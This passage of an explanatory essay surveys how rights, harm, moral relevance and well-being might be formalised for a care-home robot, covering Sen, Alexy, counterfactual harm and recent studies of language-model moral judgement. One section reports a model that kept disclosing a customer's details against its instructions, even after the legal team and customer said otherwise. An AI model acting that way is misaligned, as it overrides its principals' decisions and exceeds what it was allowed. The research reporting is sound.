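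Suppose instead that *a*, *b* and *c* are three colours for the village hall, and that each man ranks them as before. Nobody has a private claim over the colour of the hall, so the first two steps no longer apply and there is no cycle. But a rule that uses only the rankings has to treat the two cases alike, because the rankings are the same. To protect Prude's choice of reading without also letting him decide the hall's colour, the rule needs information about which features of each alternative are whose business. A rule that uses this information to protect private choices can't always follow people's preferences, even when they are unanimous.

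We may well be right to respond by ignoring nosy preferences, such as Prude's wish to keep the book from Lewd. But doing so means accepting the main point, because we can't recognise a nosy preference without knowing what it is about.

The conflict is also hard to escape by changing the account of liberty. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* derives a version of it for Philip Pettit's republican theory, whose formal structure is close to Sen's. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has since proved that the conflict remains even if each person describes the same events from a different perspective.

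It is less clear which side should give way. Cote gives two cases that point in opposite directions. In the first, masters have broken their slaves so thoroughly that everyone, slaves included, prefers slavery to continue, and liberty should clearly prevail. The second is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Both would rather be forced to cooperate than be free to choose, and if enough is at stake, it seems plausible that their preference should prevail.

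### The last word or a permitted move

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Sen had misdescribed rights. In his view, a right protects people's choices from interference, and the outcome is whatever results from everybody's choices. A right doesn't entitle people to have society adopt their ranking of whole outcomes.

Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, illustrate the difference with two people, here called Ann and Ben, who each own a white shirt and a blue one. Each outcome below lists Ann's shirt first. Ann wants to match, and ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, white–white, blue–blue, white–blue, blue–white. Ben wants to differ, and ranks them white–blue, blue–white, white–white, blue–blue.

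If Ann and Ben are each decisive whenever only their own shirt is at issue, Ben's right excludes white–white, because he prefers white–blue, and blue–blue, because he prefers blue–white. Ann's right excludes the other two outcomes for similar reasons. No outcome is left, and this time the argument didn't use the Pareto condition.

Yet two people can both choose their own shirts. Suppose they dress at the same time, neither knowing what the other wants, and each picks the shirt whose worst result is less bad. Both then wear white. Ben would have preferred white–blue, so on Sen's definition society has failed to respect his right, although he chose his shirt himself. If each had instead picked the shirt that could lead to the best result, Ann would have worn white and Ben blue. The outcome changes although the preferences are the same, and neither outcome violates anyone's rights. A rule that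 determines the outcome from preferences alone therefore can't express the right to choose a shirt.

Nozick's critics and followers in economics turned to *game forms*. A game form lists the players, the moves open to each, and the outcome of every combination of moves, but not their preferences. To represent rights, one divides the moves into permissible and impermissible ones.

| | Right as decisiveness | Right as a permitted move |
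|---|---|---|
| What the right-holder has | The last word on certain pairs of outcomes | A choice of moves, and protection from certain moves by others |
| Inputs | Everyone's preferences; which features of an outcome are private to whom | The moves available to each person; which are permissible; what people actually did |
| What counts as a violation | Society chooses the outcome that the right-holder ranks lower | Somebody makes an impermissible move |

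Someone has to decide which moves are permissible. In *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, Suzumura and Yoshihara model a society that makes this decision by choosing a game form, and then plays the game. Cote points out that most deontologists would object to deciding people's rights by collective choice.

Many rights can't be fully specified by a list of permissible physical moves. An employer may dismiss a worker, but not for being a Muslim. Pattanaik and Xu suggest classifying whole plans instead of single moves. If the worker can practise Hinduism or Islam, the employer has four plans: dismiss her either way, keep her either way, dismiss her only if she is a Hindu, or dismiss her only if she is a Muslim. The last two are impermissible. To identify a violation, we therefore need to know what the employer would have done if the worker had chosen differently, which is evidence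 of motive.

Engineers can run this test more easily on a robot than on an employer. They can present the robot with a dry step and the company's instruction about call-outs, then with an icy step and no instruction, and see when it refuses. Some programmers write intentions explicitly into a machine's rules, but this behavioural test works even when nobody has. The test isn't perfect, because an employer who dislikes Hindus and Muslims equally would dismiss the worker either way, which Pattanaik and Xu's scheme permits.

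Pattanaik and Xu's other complication concerns threats. Suppose a new law lets women go out unescorted, but a husband intends to punish his wife if she does. Staying at home is worth 100 to her, going out and being punished 10, and going out unpunished 40. She stays at home, and would do so even without the threat. They see this as a potential violation of her right, but not an actual one. If going out unpunished were worth 120 to her, she would be staying at home out of fear, and they think her husband would have violated her right. So we may need to know people's preferences, which a game form leaves out, to tell whether a violation has occurred.

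A robot that would block the resident's way may thus make her unfree to go out even while she sleeps, but on Pattanaik and Xu's account it actually violates her right only if she would otherwise have gone out. This result is uncomfortable when people have adaptive preferences. If a husband's threats had taught his wife to love staying at home, he would no longer be violating her right by threatening her.

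### A measure of disrespect for rights

Game forms also don't show which right someone has infringed, or how badly. Cote's alternative represents each right as a set of propositions that a person is at liberty to make true, such as "I criticise the government", or has a claim on others to make true, such as "my debtor repays me". The right is infringed if she can't actually do some of the things she is at liberty to do, or hasn't received some of the things she has a claim to.

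Cote then measures how far a state of affairs disrespects one person's rights:

*f* = sum, over all her rights, of (depth of infringement × importance of the right)

Depth is the fraction of the right's propositions that are missing. Importance comes from a ranking of gambles, such as an 80 per cent chance of keeping only free speech and a 20 per cent chance of losing every right. Having no rights scores 0 and a person's most important natural right scores 1. This scale assumes that everyone's rights matter equally at birth. Cote would let people rank their own rights, but with limits to stop a regime from improving its score by teaching citizens not to care about their rights.

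The main result concerns how to combine these personal scores into a ranking of whole societies. Cote requires that the ranking not depend on whose rights suffer, the choice of unit, or people whom a decision doesn't affect. Copying the entire population, infringements included, must not change the verdict. Any increase in someone's score must make things worse, and spreading a given amount of disrespect more evenly must make them better. Small changes must not cause jumps.

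Cote proves that the ranking must then be based on applying some function to every person's score and comparing the averages. The function, such as squaring, has to be increasing and strictly convex, so that each further infringement counts for more when someone's rights are already badly infringed. Suppose two residents of a care home each have a right to move about, with an importance of 0.9. If the staff lock both in for 8 hours a day, each resident loses a third of that right and scores 0.3. If they lock one in for 16 hours and leave the other alone, the scores are 0.6 and 0. The totals are equal, but the average of the squares is 0.09 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, so the second arrangement is more illiberal.

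The condition that unaffected people never matter is open to doubt. Perhaps slavery is worse because the masters enjoy all the rights that the slaves lack. Dropping the condition leads to a different formula, a weighted average in which the people whose rights fare worst get the largest weights.

The theorem establishes the form of the measure, but not which rights people have, how important each is, or how convex the function should be. Measuring depth also raises the same difficulties as counting options. An eight-hour night lock removes a third of the resident's freedom of movement if we list one proposition for each hour, but less than a third if we also list visits to shops that are open only during the day.

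Consent and history affect which rights people have before the calculation starts. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld used the word *power* for an ability to change one's own or other people's rights. If the resident agrees to a locked door, she exercises a power, and a lock that would have infringed her rights before may no longer do so. Cote acknowledges that the framework omits powers and takes everybody's current rights as given, so someone has to work out those rights from past agreements, promises and crimes.

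When Cote adapts the measure to a single agent, it matters who commits an infringement. The agent's reasons against an action depend on the total amount of disrespect for rights, not the average, since a violation is no easier to justify in a populous country. Infringements for which the agent would be personally responsible get extra weight, so the robot has a stronger reason not to lock the resident in than to undo a lock set by somebody else. How to weigh such reasons against welfare when the consequences are uncertain is a further problem.

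### Light, moderate and serious

Existing indices of freedom get their numbers from graders. The Human Freedom Index averages scores from 0 to 10 on 76 indicators, which Cote compares to averaging a person's weight in kilograms with her temperature in degrees. Constitutional courts grade interferences with rights too, and the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has tried to state the logic behind their decisions. *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003) sets out Alexy's *weight formula*:

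*W* = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂)

The top line describes the right that a measure interferes with, and the bottom line the right or aim that the measure serves. *I*₁ is the intensity of the interference, and *I*₂ is how badly the competing aim would suffer without the measure. Each is 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the general importance of the two principles, and they cancel out if equal. *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliability of the factual assumptions, with 1 for certain, ½ for plausible and ¼ for not evidently false. The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the measure may stand if it is below 1. Alexy leaves a tie, where the result is exactly 1, to the legislature.

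One of Alexy's examples is the duty to print health warnings on cigarette packets. The duty is a light interference with producers' freedom to pursue their occupation, while the danger to health is serious, so the result is 1/4 and the duty stands. In another example, the satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple", and a court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court regarded the award as a serious interference with free expression. Alexy grades the first insult as at most a moderate injury to the officer's personality rights, which gives 4/2 = 2, so the magazine wins on that point. He grades the second as a serious injury, which gives 4/4 = 1, so the damages for it could stand.

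The usual objection is that the grades are judgements presented as arithmetic. Jürgen Habermas complained that courts have no rational standard for such weighing, so they do it arbitrarily or out of habit. Alexy replies that the numbers stand for judgements and were never meant to replace them. We can give reasons for calling a printed warning a light interference, and an opponent can dispute those reasons. A syllogism also depends on premises that have to be justified separately, but setting it out shows which premises someone has to defend.

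This is a good reply as long as only the grades differ, because any numbers that increase from light to serious would then give the same verdict. It is less convincing when the formula multiplies grades by reliability. Suppose a serious danger that is only plausible conflicts with a moderate interference that is certain. On Alexy's scale these tie, because 4 × ½ = 2. If the grades were 1, 2 and 3, the danger would count for only 1.5 and the right would prevail. Alexy's reason for doubling is that rights resist interference more and more strongly as it becomes more intense. That supports a scale with growing steps, but not doubling in particular.

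The locked door could easily be such a case. If locking it for one night is a moderate interference and a serious fall is plausible, the result is a tie. If the designers grade the interference as serious because it recurs every night, the result is 2 and the robot should open the door. The formula shows that they disagree about the grade, but they still have to settle it themselves.

### Did the car harm Bob?

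Harm is a useful test of how precisely such inputs can be defined, because it seems to depend on who caused what as well as on how people end up. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, consider a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent survive. But Treatment 1 kills nobody, whereas about half of the patients whom Treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it.

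Their definition compares what happened with what would have happened under a *default action*, here giving no treatment:

harm = expected value of max{0, utility under the default action − actual utility}

Taking the maximum means that gains to some patients don't cancel losses to others. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. A decision-maker can then multiply the expected harm by a number *λ*, which sets how averse to harm it should be, and subtract the result from the ordinary expected utility. With *λ* = 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7.

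When the survival rates are equal, this doesn't lower anyone's chance of survival. But suppose an improved Treatment 2 cures 85 per cent and kills 15 per cent. Its harm is 0.075, so it scores 0.775. Doctors who followed the formula with *λ* = 1 would still choose Treatment 1, and five more patients in every hundred would die than with Treatment 2. A patient who only wants to survive, and can't know whether she would recover untreated, has good reason to object, and deontologists would have to tell her that it matters who or what kills her.

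*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) starts instead from a *default utility*, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse than the default utility and taking that action instead of some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. The harm is *strict* if the alternative would not actually have led to something even worse.

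Their test of causation lets us hold some facts fixed while we imagine the alternative. For example, a man might die of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died even without the heart attack, so simply comparing the two outcomes shows no harm. But if we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death.

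Their main example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. It steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. Had it done nothing, it would have hit the other car and injured him much more severely. Bob says that he could have avoided both if the car had alerted him. Let the utility of the worse crash be 0, of hitting the fence 0.5, and of escaping injury 1. Both definitions can give either answer:

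| Definition | Baseline | Did the car harm Bob? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Default action: do nothing | No, because he would have ended up at 0 |
| Counterfactual | Default action: alert Bob, assuming he is right about his driving | Yes, by 0.5 |
| Causal | Default utility 1; the car could only hit the fence or do nothing | Yes, but not strictly |
| Causal | Default utility 1; the car could also have alerted Bob, who is right about his driving | Yes, strictly |
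| Causal | Default utility 0.5 | No |

Beckers and colleagues want to show that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which actions were available and how well off Bob was entitled to be. They don't claim to resolve the dispute. They regard the flexible default as an advantage, because ordinary judgements vary in the same way. For example, someone who leaves no tip may harm a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects them.

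A baseline set by a default action and one set by a default level of utility can give different verdicts. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction much worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did that, so the counterfactual definition finds no harm. Beckers and colleagues think this verdict is clearly wrong, and their definition avoids it because its default is a level of utility. However, Richens and colleagues allow different baselines for different questions, and comparing the prescription with giving no drug would show the harm.

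Richens and colleagues offer a more troubling pair of cases. In one, Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which prevents a more skilled thief from stealing two. In the other, Bob is about to die under torture, and Alice, who can't rescue him, shoots him to give him a painless death. Most people would say Alice harms Bob in the first case but not the second. Yet the two cases have the same causal structure and, on a simple scale, the same utilities.

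To distinguish the theft from the shot, Richens and colleagues count only the direct effect of the theft but the total effect of the shot, because Alice fired to prevent the torture, so her purpose determines which effects count. Beckers and colleagues would also need something beyond the causal structure, such as a lower default utility for a man facing torture. Under either definition, a machine must consider intentions and entitlements before it can calculate harm, because it needs them to choose the baseline.

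Richens and colleagues nevertheless prove that ignoring counterfactuals can lead to needless harm, meaning that another action would do less harm and be at least as good for the person. Under mild conditions, for any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, the world could change in such a way that pursuing the objective causes needless harm. Retraining the machine after the change doesn't prevent this. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, taking harm into account meant choosing a dose slightly below the most effective one, which reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent.

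Later versions of the paper add a reply to the causal definition. Richens and colleagues say that this definition counts harmless actions as harmful and can't handle continuous quantities like a drug dose. Beckers and colleagues concede that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, but expect most practical cases to involve few variables. They have separately extended their definition to amounts of harm.

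### What the robot would have to know

On this view, a robot at the locked door needs information that neither a forecast of the resident's well-being nor a list of her options contains:

- **Who locked the door, and with what authority.** Cote's weights for personal responsibility depend on this.
- **When the robot would refuse.** If it would refuse on a dry night as well, the ice isn't its reason.
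- **What she agreed to.** This includes when she agreed, what she understood, and whether she has withdrawn her consent since.
- **Which of her rights the lock affects.** The robot needs to know how much of each right she loses and how important it is.
- **What she would do if nobody stopped her.** On Pattanaik and Xu's account, this may determine whether a standing threat to block her way is an actual violation.
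- **What she is entitled to expect.** If the baseline is an open door, a refusal may harm her, but if it is a door that she asked someone to lock, it may not.

Even a complete record might not settle what the robot should do. Suppose it contains a care plan in which the resident, soon after her diagnosis, asked for a locked door at night, and she is now asking the robot to open it. Normally, a later wish cancels an earlier agreement. But she may have signed the plan because she foresaw nights like this one and didn't want anyone to act on what she said on them.

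## The view that no fixed list of inputs is enough

If the resident signed her care plan because she foresaw nights like this one, it is hard to say how tonight's request should count. On most nights, her asking to go out is a reason to open the door. Tonight it may be no reason at all, and it may even be a reason to keep the door locked if asking to go out at 2 a.m. is a sign of the confusion she wanted the lock for. A robot can therefore have her request on its list of inputs and still be unable to tell whether it counts for or against opening the door.

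*Moral particularists* think that any moral reason could behave like this. Their opponents, *generalists*, think that morality rests on principles. The leading particularist, Jonathan Dancy, defends *holism* about reasons, the claim that a fact that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humour is often a reason to make it, and a stronger one if the mood is too sombre. But if the remark would also be offensive, its humour may be no reason to make it, and is sometimes a reason to keep quiet. Similarly, lying usually counts against what someone says, but in a game of bluff it is part of the fun.

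A list of facts with fixed weights can't capture how a fact's moral weight changes with the situation. If being funny is worth three points at a party, it is also worth three points at a funeral. John McDowell, whose work inspired many particularists, concluded that people who know what to do don't know it by applying universal principles. In his view, a good person is "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way".

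### Can rules depend on context?

Generalists reply that reasons can depend on context and still follow rules. On one reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the act is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Happiness then matters in some contexts and not others, as holism claims, but a single principle determines when. Dancy answers that if holism is true, our reasons could fit a set of principles only by "cosmic accident". Generalists don't see why it would be an accident, since whether principles hold depends on what goodness and rightness are. They reply to McDowell that grammar has rules even though fluent speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without consulting one.

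So neither holism nor the skill of good judges shows that morality has no rules. But the generalists' replies don't supply the rules, and someone programming a robot needs them.

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, show how much dependence on context a formal theory can allow. They represent a moral theory by a function *N*, which specifies the properties that matter in each context, and a relation ⊵, which specifies which sets of properties outweigh which others. Let *N*(*x*, *K*) be the relevant properties that option *x* has in context *K*. Then *x* is permissible if

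*N*(*x*, *K*) ⊵ *N*(*y*, *K*) for every available option *y*.

They illustrate the need for this with an example of Sen's. A polite dinner guest may take any piece of cake except the biggest. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium one. If the big piece has gone, the medium one is now the biggest, so taking it would be greedy. No ranking of the three pieces gives both verdicts, because the first requires the medium and small pieces to tie and the second requires the small one to rank higher. Both verdicts are easy to represent if the relevant property is being the biggest piece on offer, and having it is worse than lacking it.

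The example of the funny remark also fits this framework. Where being funny is no reason for or against the remark, *N* can leave that property out. Where it is a reason against, the relation ⊵ can capture this because it ranks whole sets of properties. The set {funny} can rank above the empty set, while {funny, at a funeral} ranks below {at a funeral}.

This seems to accommodate the particularist argument without refuting it. Dietrich and List point out that if we allow every possible property, every possible pattern of verdicts has a representation of this kind. We could say, one case at a time, that "being option *x* in context *K*" outweighs "being option *y* in context *K*". This would list verdicts without explaining them, and Dietrich and List suggest excluding such properties. A particularist can accept that some *N* and some ⊵ fit our moral judgements, and deny only that anyone could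 write them down in a finite number of words. To refute that, a generalist would have to write them down, using properties that explain the verdicts.

### Learning what matters from people

If nobody can write down what matters in each context, perhaps a machine can learn it from examples, as children presumably do. The best-known early attempt was Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. They trained a language model on a large collection of people's judgements about everyday situations. Users could describe a situation in their own words and get a verdict, or ask which of two actions was worse, but Delphi gave no account of the facts behind its verdicts.

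Kilov and colleagues object that predicting people's moral judgements is different from reasoning well about morality. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. The objection applies less clearly to training on people's comparisons of answers, which later became common, but those comparisons also leave out why people preferred one answer to another.

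Other researchers try to learn which facts are relevant. The system in *Morality is Contextual* (2025) uses human judgements to sort scenarios into groups. It then has a language model extract exactly five features of the context for each group, such as "food theft" or "survival motivation", and infers how much each feature matters. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) proposes that an artificial moral assistant should vary its precepts with the context, because no precept holds everywhere, but keep a fixed set of abstract values, such as loyalty. Both approaches are compromises with particularism. Dancy would presumably object that loyalty need not always count in favour of an act, since one can be loyal to a gang.

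### Finding the relevant facts in a story

In the 2025 experiments by Kilov and colleagues, several language models did worse than people at finding the relevant facts in 12 new stories full of irrelevant detail. The researchers had also removed morally loaded words from the stories. In one, which never uses the word "neglect", Ethan volunteers for a cat rescue and visits a family to see whether their home would suit a cat. The day is warm, a train passes, and Ethan is slim, tall and bisexual. The family's three children are thin, wear threadbare clothes with holes in them, and try to hug him. He turns the home down, and his boss tells him not to mention what he saw to anyone else. The question is what, if anything, Ethan should do next.

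Models and people did the same five tasks, starting with naming up to five relevant features and dividing 100 points among them. For each set of stories, 22 members of the public each answered three stories. Twelve professional philosophers also answered the new stories. The researchers chose the best human answer to each story and used each model's first answer.

Other members of the public then compared the answers two at a time. In the first experiment, which used the published stories, 590 people made 2,016 comparisons. In the second, which used the new stories, 586 people made 2,688. The researchers used these comparisons to estimate how each model's answers would compare with those of the non-philosophers. The table shows their estimates for the first task, finding the relevant features, converted into the chance that an assessor would prefer the model's answer.

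| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

On the new stories, Claude and Gemini were also significantly worse than people at weighting the features. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five tasks.

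The differences are fairly small. Both experiments set the models a hard test by comparing each with the best of several human answers, so that difficulty doesn't explain why Claude went from slightly better than people to clearly worse. Irrelevant detail may explain the change, and so may the fact that the models could have been trained on the published stories but not the new ones. The new stories differed from the published ones in both respects, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

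Four of the six models identified missing information better than people did on the published stories, but only Gemini did so on the new ones. This task was also easier than the one a robot faces, because the question asked what else might be relevant. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains why noticing a gap without such a prompt is harder. Nothing in a request marks a fact it omits, whereas the possible readings of an ambiguous request are visible in its wording. A model can therefore assume a value for the missing fact without saying so and give a confident answer. The request "please open the door", for example, gives no sign that there might be a care plan.

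### Listing facts and acting on them

The models in those experiments are now old. In 2026, Kilov and colleagues tested eight newer ones, which listed much the same moral features whether or not the cases contained irrelevant noise. Some of that noise came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models by placing short emotional passages, about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before moral questions. In easy cases, unpleasant passages made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, over 30 per cent less likely on average to choose the action that followed a moral rule. GPT-4.1, the only one of the four that wasn't small, showed no significant effect in two of the three sets of cases. This kind of distraction may mainly affect small models.

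But a model that lists the right facts may still not act on them. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine models a job and a decision to make. In one scenario, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak, but has instructions to wait for a legal review. In another, it must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a financial services customer asks what happens to their data, and the model has instructions to send a link to the privacy policy rather than answer directly.

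Libert and colleagues wrote each scenario in five wordings that kept every number and morally relevant fact the same. They also raised the stakes in five steps, and ran each combination 100 times. With the stakes held constant, rewording changed how often the models took the action in question, by up to 99 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 97 for GPT-5.4. For eight of the nine models, the rate changed by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. The models responded more sensibly to the stakes. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, the rate moved fairly steadily in one direction as the stakes rose, or hardly moved.

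The researchers also added facts that resolved each dilemma, so that everyone involved wanted the same thing and the relevant authority allowed it. This comes close to a test of holism, because a new fact cancels a reason that held before. In the financial scenario, Claude Sonnet nearly always told the customer the details. It continued to do so after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said they would rather read the policy online. It chose correctly in about 72 per cent of the resolved versions of this scenario, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-5.4 got all of them right, although it was inconsistent when the dilemma was unresolved.

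GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus took both of the 2026 tests. All three listed stable sets of facts in one test but gave unstable verdicts in the other, which suggests that the instability arises somewhere between identifying the facts and deciding. This is only tentative, because Libert and colleagues used just three scenarios and chose dilemmas in which either action was defensible. In such close cases, a slight difference in wording could change the decision.

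### No agreed answers to learn from

A machine that learns from examples needs correctly labelled ones. If a doctor labels a scan as cancer, a biopsy can show whether the label was right, but no comparable test exists for moral judgements. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of tests of moral competence, criticises most of them for comparing models with a supposed "ground truth" when reasonable people disagree about morality. ETHICS, a widely used set of moral test cases, deals with this by leaving out cases on which its raters disagreed. That makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the cases in which people most need help.

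One response is to score the reasoning instead of the verdict. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,000 scenarios, using 23,018 criteria written by experts, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*. People who would give Ethan opposite advice could still agree that a good answer has to mention the children. Writing separate criteria for each scenario, about 23 on average, is roughly what a particularist would recommend, but those criteria don't tell a machine what matters in the next scenario.

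Another response is to test for consistency, which doesn't require anyone to know the right verdict. In the financial scenario, Claude Sonnet almost always disclosed the details, while Kimi K2.6 followed the instruction to hold back 85 to 90 per cent of the time. Libert and colleagues gave both a consistency score of about 0.8 out of 1. Someone still has to decide which changes to a case are irrelevant, and a particularist will say that no fact is irrelevant in every case. But the experimenters only have to judge the case in front of them, which may be much easier than agreeing on a verdict. Two experts checked the details that Kilov and colleagues had added to their 2026 cases, and over the first 30 they agreed almost completely that the additions didn't matter.

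A machine can be consistent and still be wrong, and Libert and colleagues present their test as a minimum requirement. A robot that never opened the door would fail, because it would keep the door locked even when the resident, her daughter and the care company all wanted it open. A robot that opened the door only when all three agreed might pass. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that training models to score well on the test could push the models towards rigid rules with a few explicit exceptions, the kind of morality that particularists reject.

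### The right verdict from the wrong facts

Suppose a robot learns from the records of many care homes, and in these records the residents who had consented to a locked door were also the ones who were calm at night. A robot that ignored consent and locked in calm residents would match every human decision in the records, but it would wrongly lock in the first calm resident who had not consented. Dietrich and List describe the general problem that two moral theories can give the same verdicts for different reasons. Some philosophers, including Jamie Dreier, think the difference in reasons matters little. That is defensible if the theories agree on every possible case, but records cover only some cases.

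The obvious remedy is to change one fact at a time, as with the dry and icy steps, and see whether the verdict changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with 22 models, and with 132 people on a subset of 20 dilemmas. Each dilemma offered a choice between following and breaking a moral rule. Sauter and Schirmer spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described someone's suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with a family member. These changes made people more willing to break the rule by about 8, 11 and 12 percentage points respectively, but most of the models responded most strongly to the benefits.

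Agreement with people on the original dilemmas said little about agreement on these changes. GPT-4o Mini matched the human majority on 65 per cent of the originals and OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, on only 35 per cent. Yet when Sauter and Schirmer added benefits or suffering, it was OpenHermes whose shifts from dilemma to dilemma followed people's more closely. (Whether a machine ought to share people's partiality to their families is another question without an agreed answer.)

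Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked inside 14 fairly small open models. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and other pairs that differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. They traced which *attention heads*, the components that bring in information from earlier words, affected the model's verdict. The heads that affected moral verdicts contributed just as much to verdicts about rudeness or risky shortcuts. Other internal features, which had seemed to detect moral content, responded mostly to the word "morally" in the prompt.

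The models did have information about which standard was at stake. When the researchers asked which standard a pair involved, every model favoured the human annotators' answer 81 to 92 per cent of the time. But when they removed or swapped the internal signal for that standard in eight of the models, the moral verdicts weakened by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of them. The tests used phrases of a few words and models far smaller than the best ones, so the figures may not carry over. Still, they are a reason not to rely on a robot's own list of relevant facts, because it could correctly report that the locked door is a matter of consent and decide almost entirely on other grounds.

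## Whether well-being can be measured and compared between people

Nearly every view described so far gives some weight to the resident's well-being. To take it into account, the robot needs a figure for how much better or worse off she would be with the door unlocked. If her daughter lies awake worrying about the night walks, the robot also needs a figure for the daughter that can be compared with the resident's.

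### Matching the data to the theory

How to measure well-being depends on what it is. Jeremy Bentham thought it consisted of pleasure and the absence of pain, and that experiences differed in value only by their intensity and duration. On this theory, the best data would be frequent reports of how people feel. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, a guide for British officials on including well-being in policy assessments, mentions an app called Mappiness that collects such reports. The app prompts users at random times to report how happy, relaxed and awake they feel, and has gathered over a million answers from tens of thousands of people since 2010.

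Blackorby and colleagues describe L. W. Sumner's account of happiness, in which a happy person both finds her life rewarding and judges that it is going well. Life-satisfaction scores are the data that match this account. Every year the UK's Office for National Statistics asks about 300,000 people to rate how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, from 0 to 10.

If well-being consists in getting what one wants, people's choices are the natural evidence. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's general manual for appraising policies, suggests estimating the value of green space from nearby house prices, or the value of a free recreational site from the time and money people spend getting there. Where researchers can't observe such choices, they ask people what they would pay for something, or which of two states of ill health they would rather live in. If well-being consists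 in objective goods, such as health and friendship, the data are indicators that an outsider can check.

| If well-being is | The matching data are | For the resident, this could mean | The data can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Momentary reports | Her mood through the day and night, with and without the lock | Whatever she values apart from feelings |
| Satisfaction with life as a whole | A score from 0 to 10 | Her answer to the survey question, if she can follow it | Lowered expectations |
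| Satisfied preference | Choices, offers to pay, health trade-offs | How often she asks to go out, and what she gives up for a walk | Mistakes, and how well off she is to begin with |
| Objective goods | Indicator lists | Her health, mobility and contact with family | How much each good matters to her |

Sen points out in *The Standard of Living* that someone can move to something she has always preferred and still end up worse off. Suppose a woman has always preferred having a garden to not having one. At 60, her well-being would be 9 with a garden and 8 without. At 80, in poorer health, it would be 4 with a garden and 3 without. If she has no garden at 60 but has one at 80, she has moved to what she prefers, yet her well-being has fallen from 8 to 4. Similarly, two people with identical preferences can have very different levels of well-being, and data on their choices would not reveal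 the difference.

The methods also give different results in practice. Using a study for the water company Anglian Water, the Treasury guidance estimates from life-satisfaction data that sewage flooding inside a home costs £145,220 per property. A survey of customers about reducing the risk of such floods gave £101,500. For sewage flooding outside the home, the two figures were £16,375 and £7,200. The guidance suggests that the first method gives higher values because it uses floods that happened, while survey respondents had to imagine a change in risk. According to the guidance, the two methods shouldn't be expected to agree in general, because people don't always want what would make them most satisfied.

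### The price of a point

British officials convert life satisfaction into money with a unit called the *WELLBY*, or well-being year. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a 0-to-10 scale, for one year. The recommended price is £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices. In HM Treasury's example, a trial finds that a policy raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years. The benefit to each participant is 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 a year, with a range of £2,000 to £3,200.

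This price dates from 2021 and is still official. The 2026 edition of the Green Book refers officials to the same guidance for the latest value. When an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in June 2026 whether she planned to update that guidance, she announced no new figure (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* describes the method as widely applied across the British government.

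HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) explains how the two ends of the price range were calculated. The lower end starts from the £70,158, in 2019 prices, at which the government already valued a year of healthy life. People with no health problems rate their lives at about 8 on average, and the paper assumes that a life rated 1 is no better than being dead. A year of healthy life is then worth 7 points, and each point is worth £70,158 ÷ 7 = £10,023. The upper end comes from a survey in which 282 people each made ten choices designed to reveal what they would pay for greater life satisfaction.

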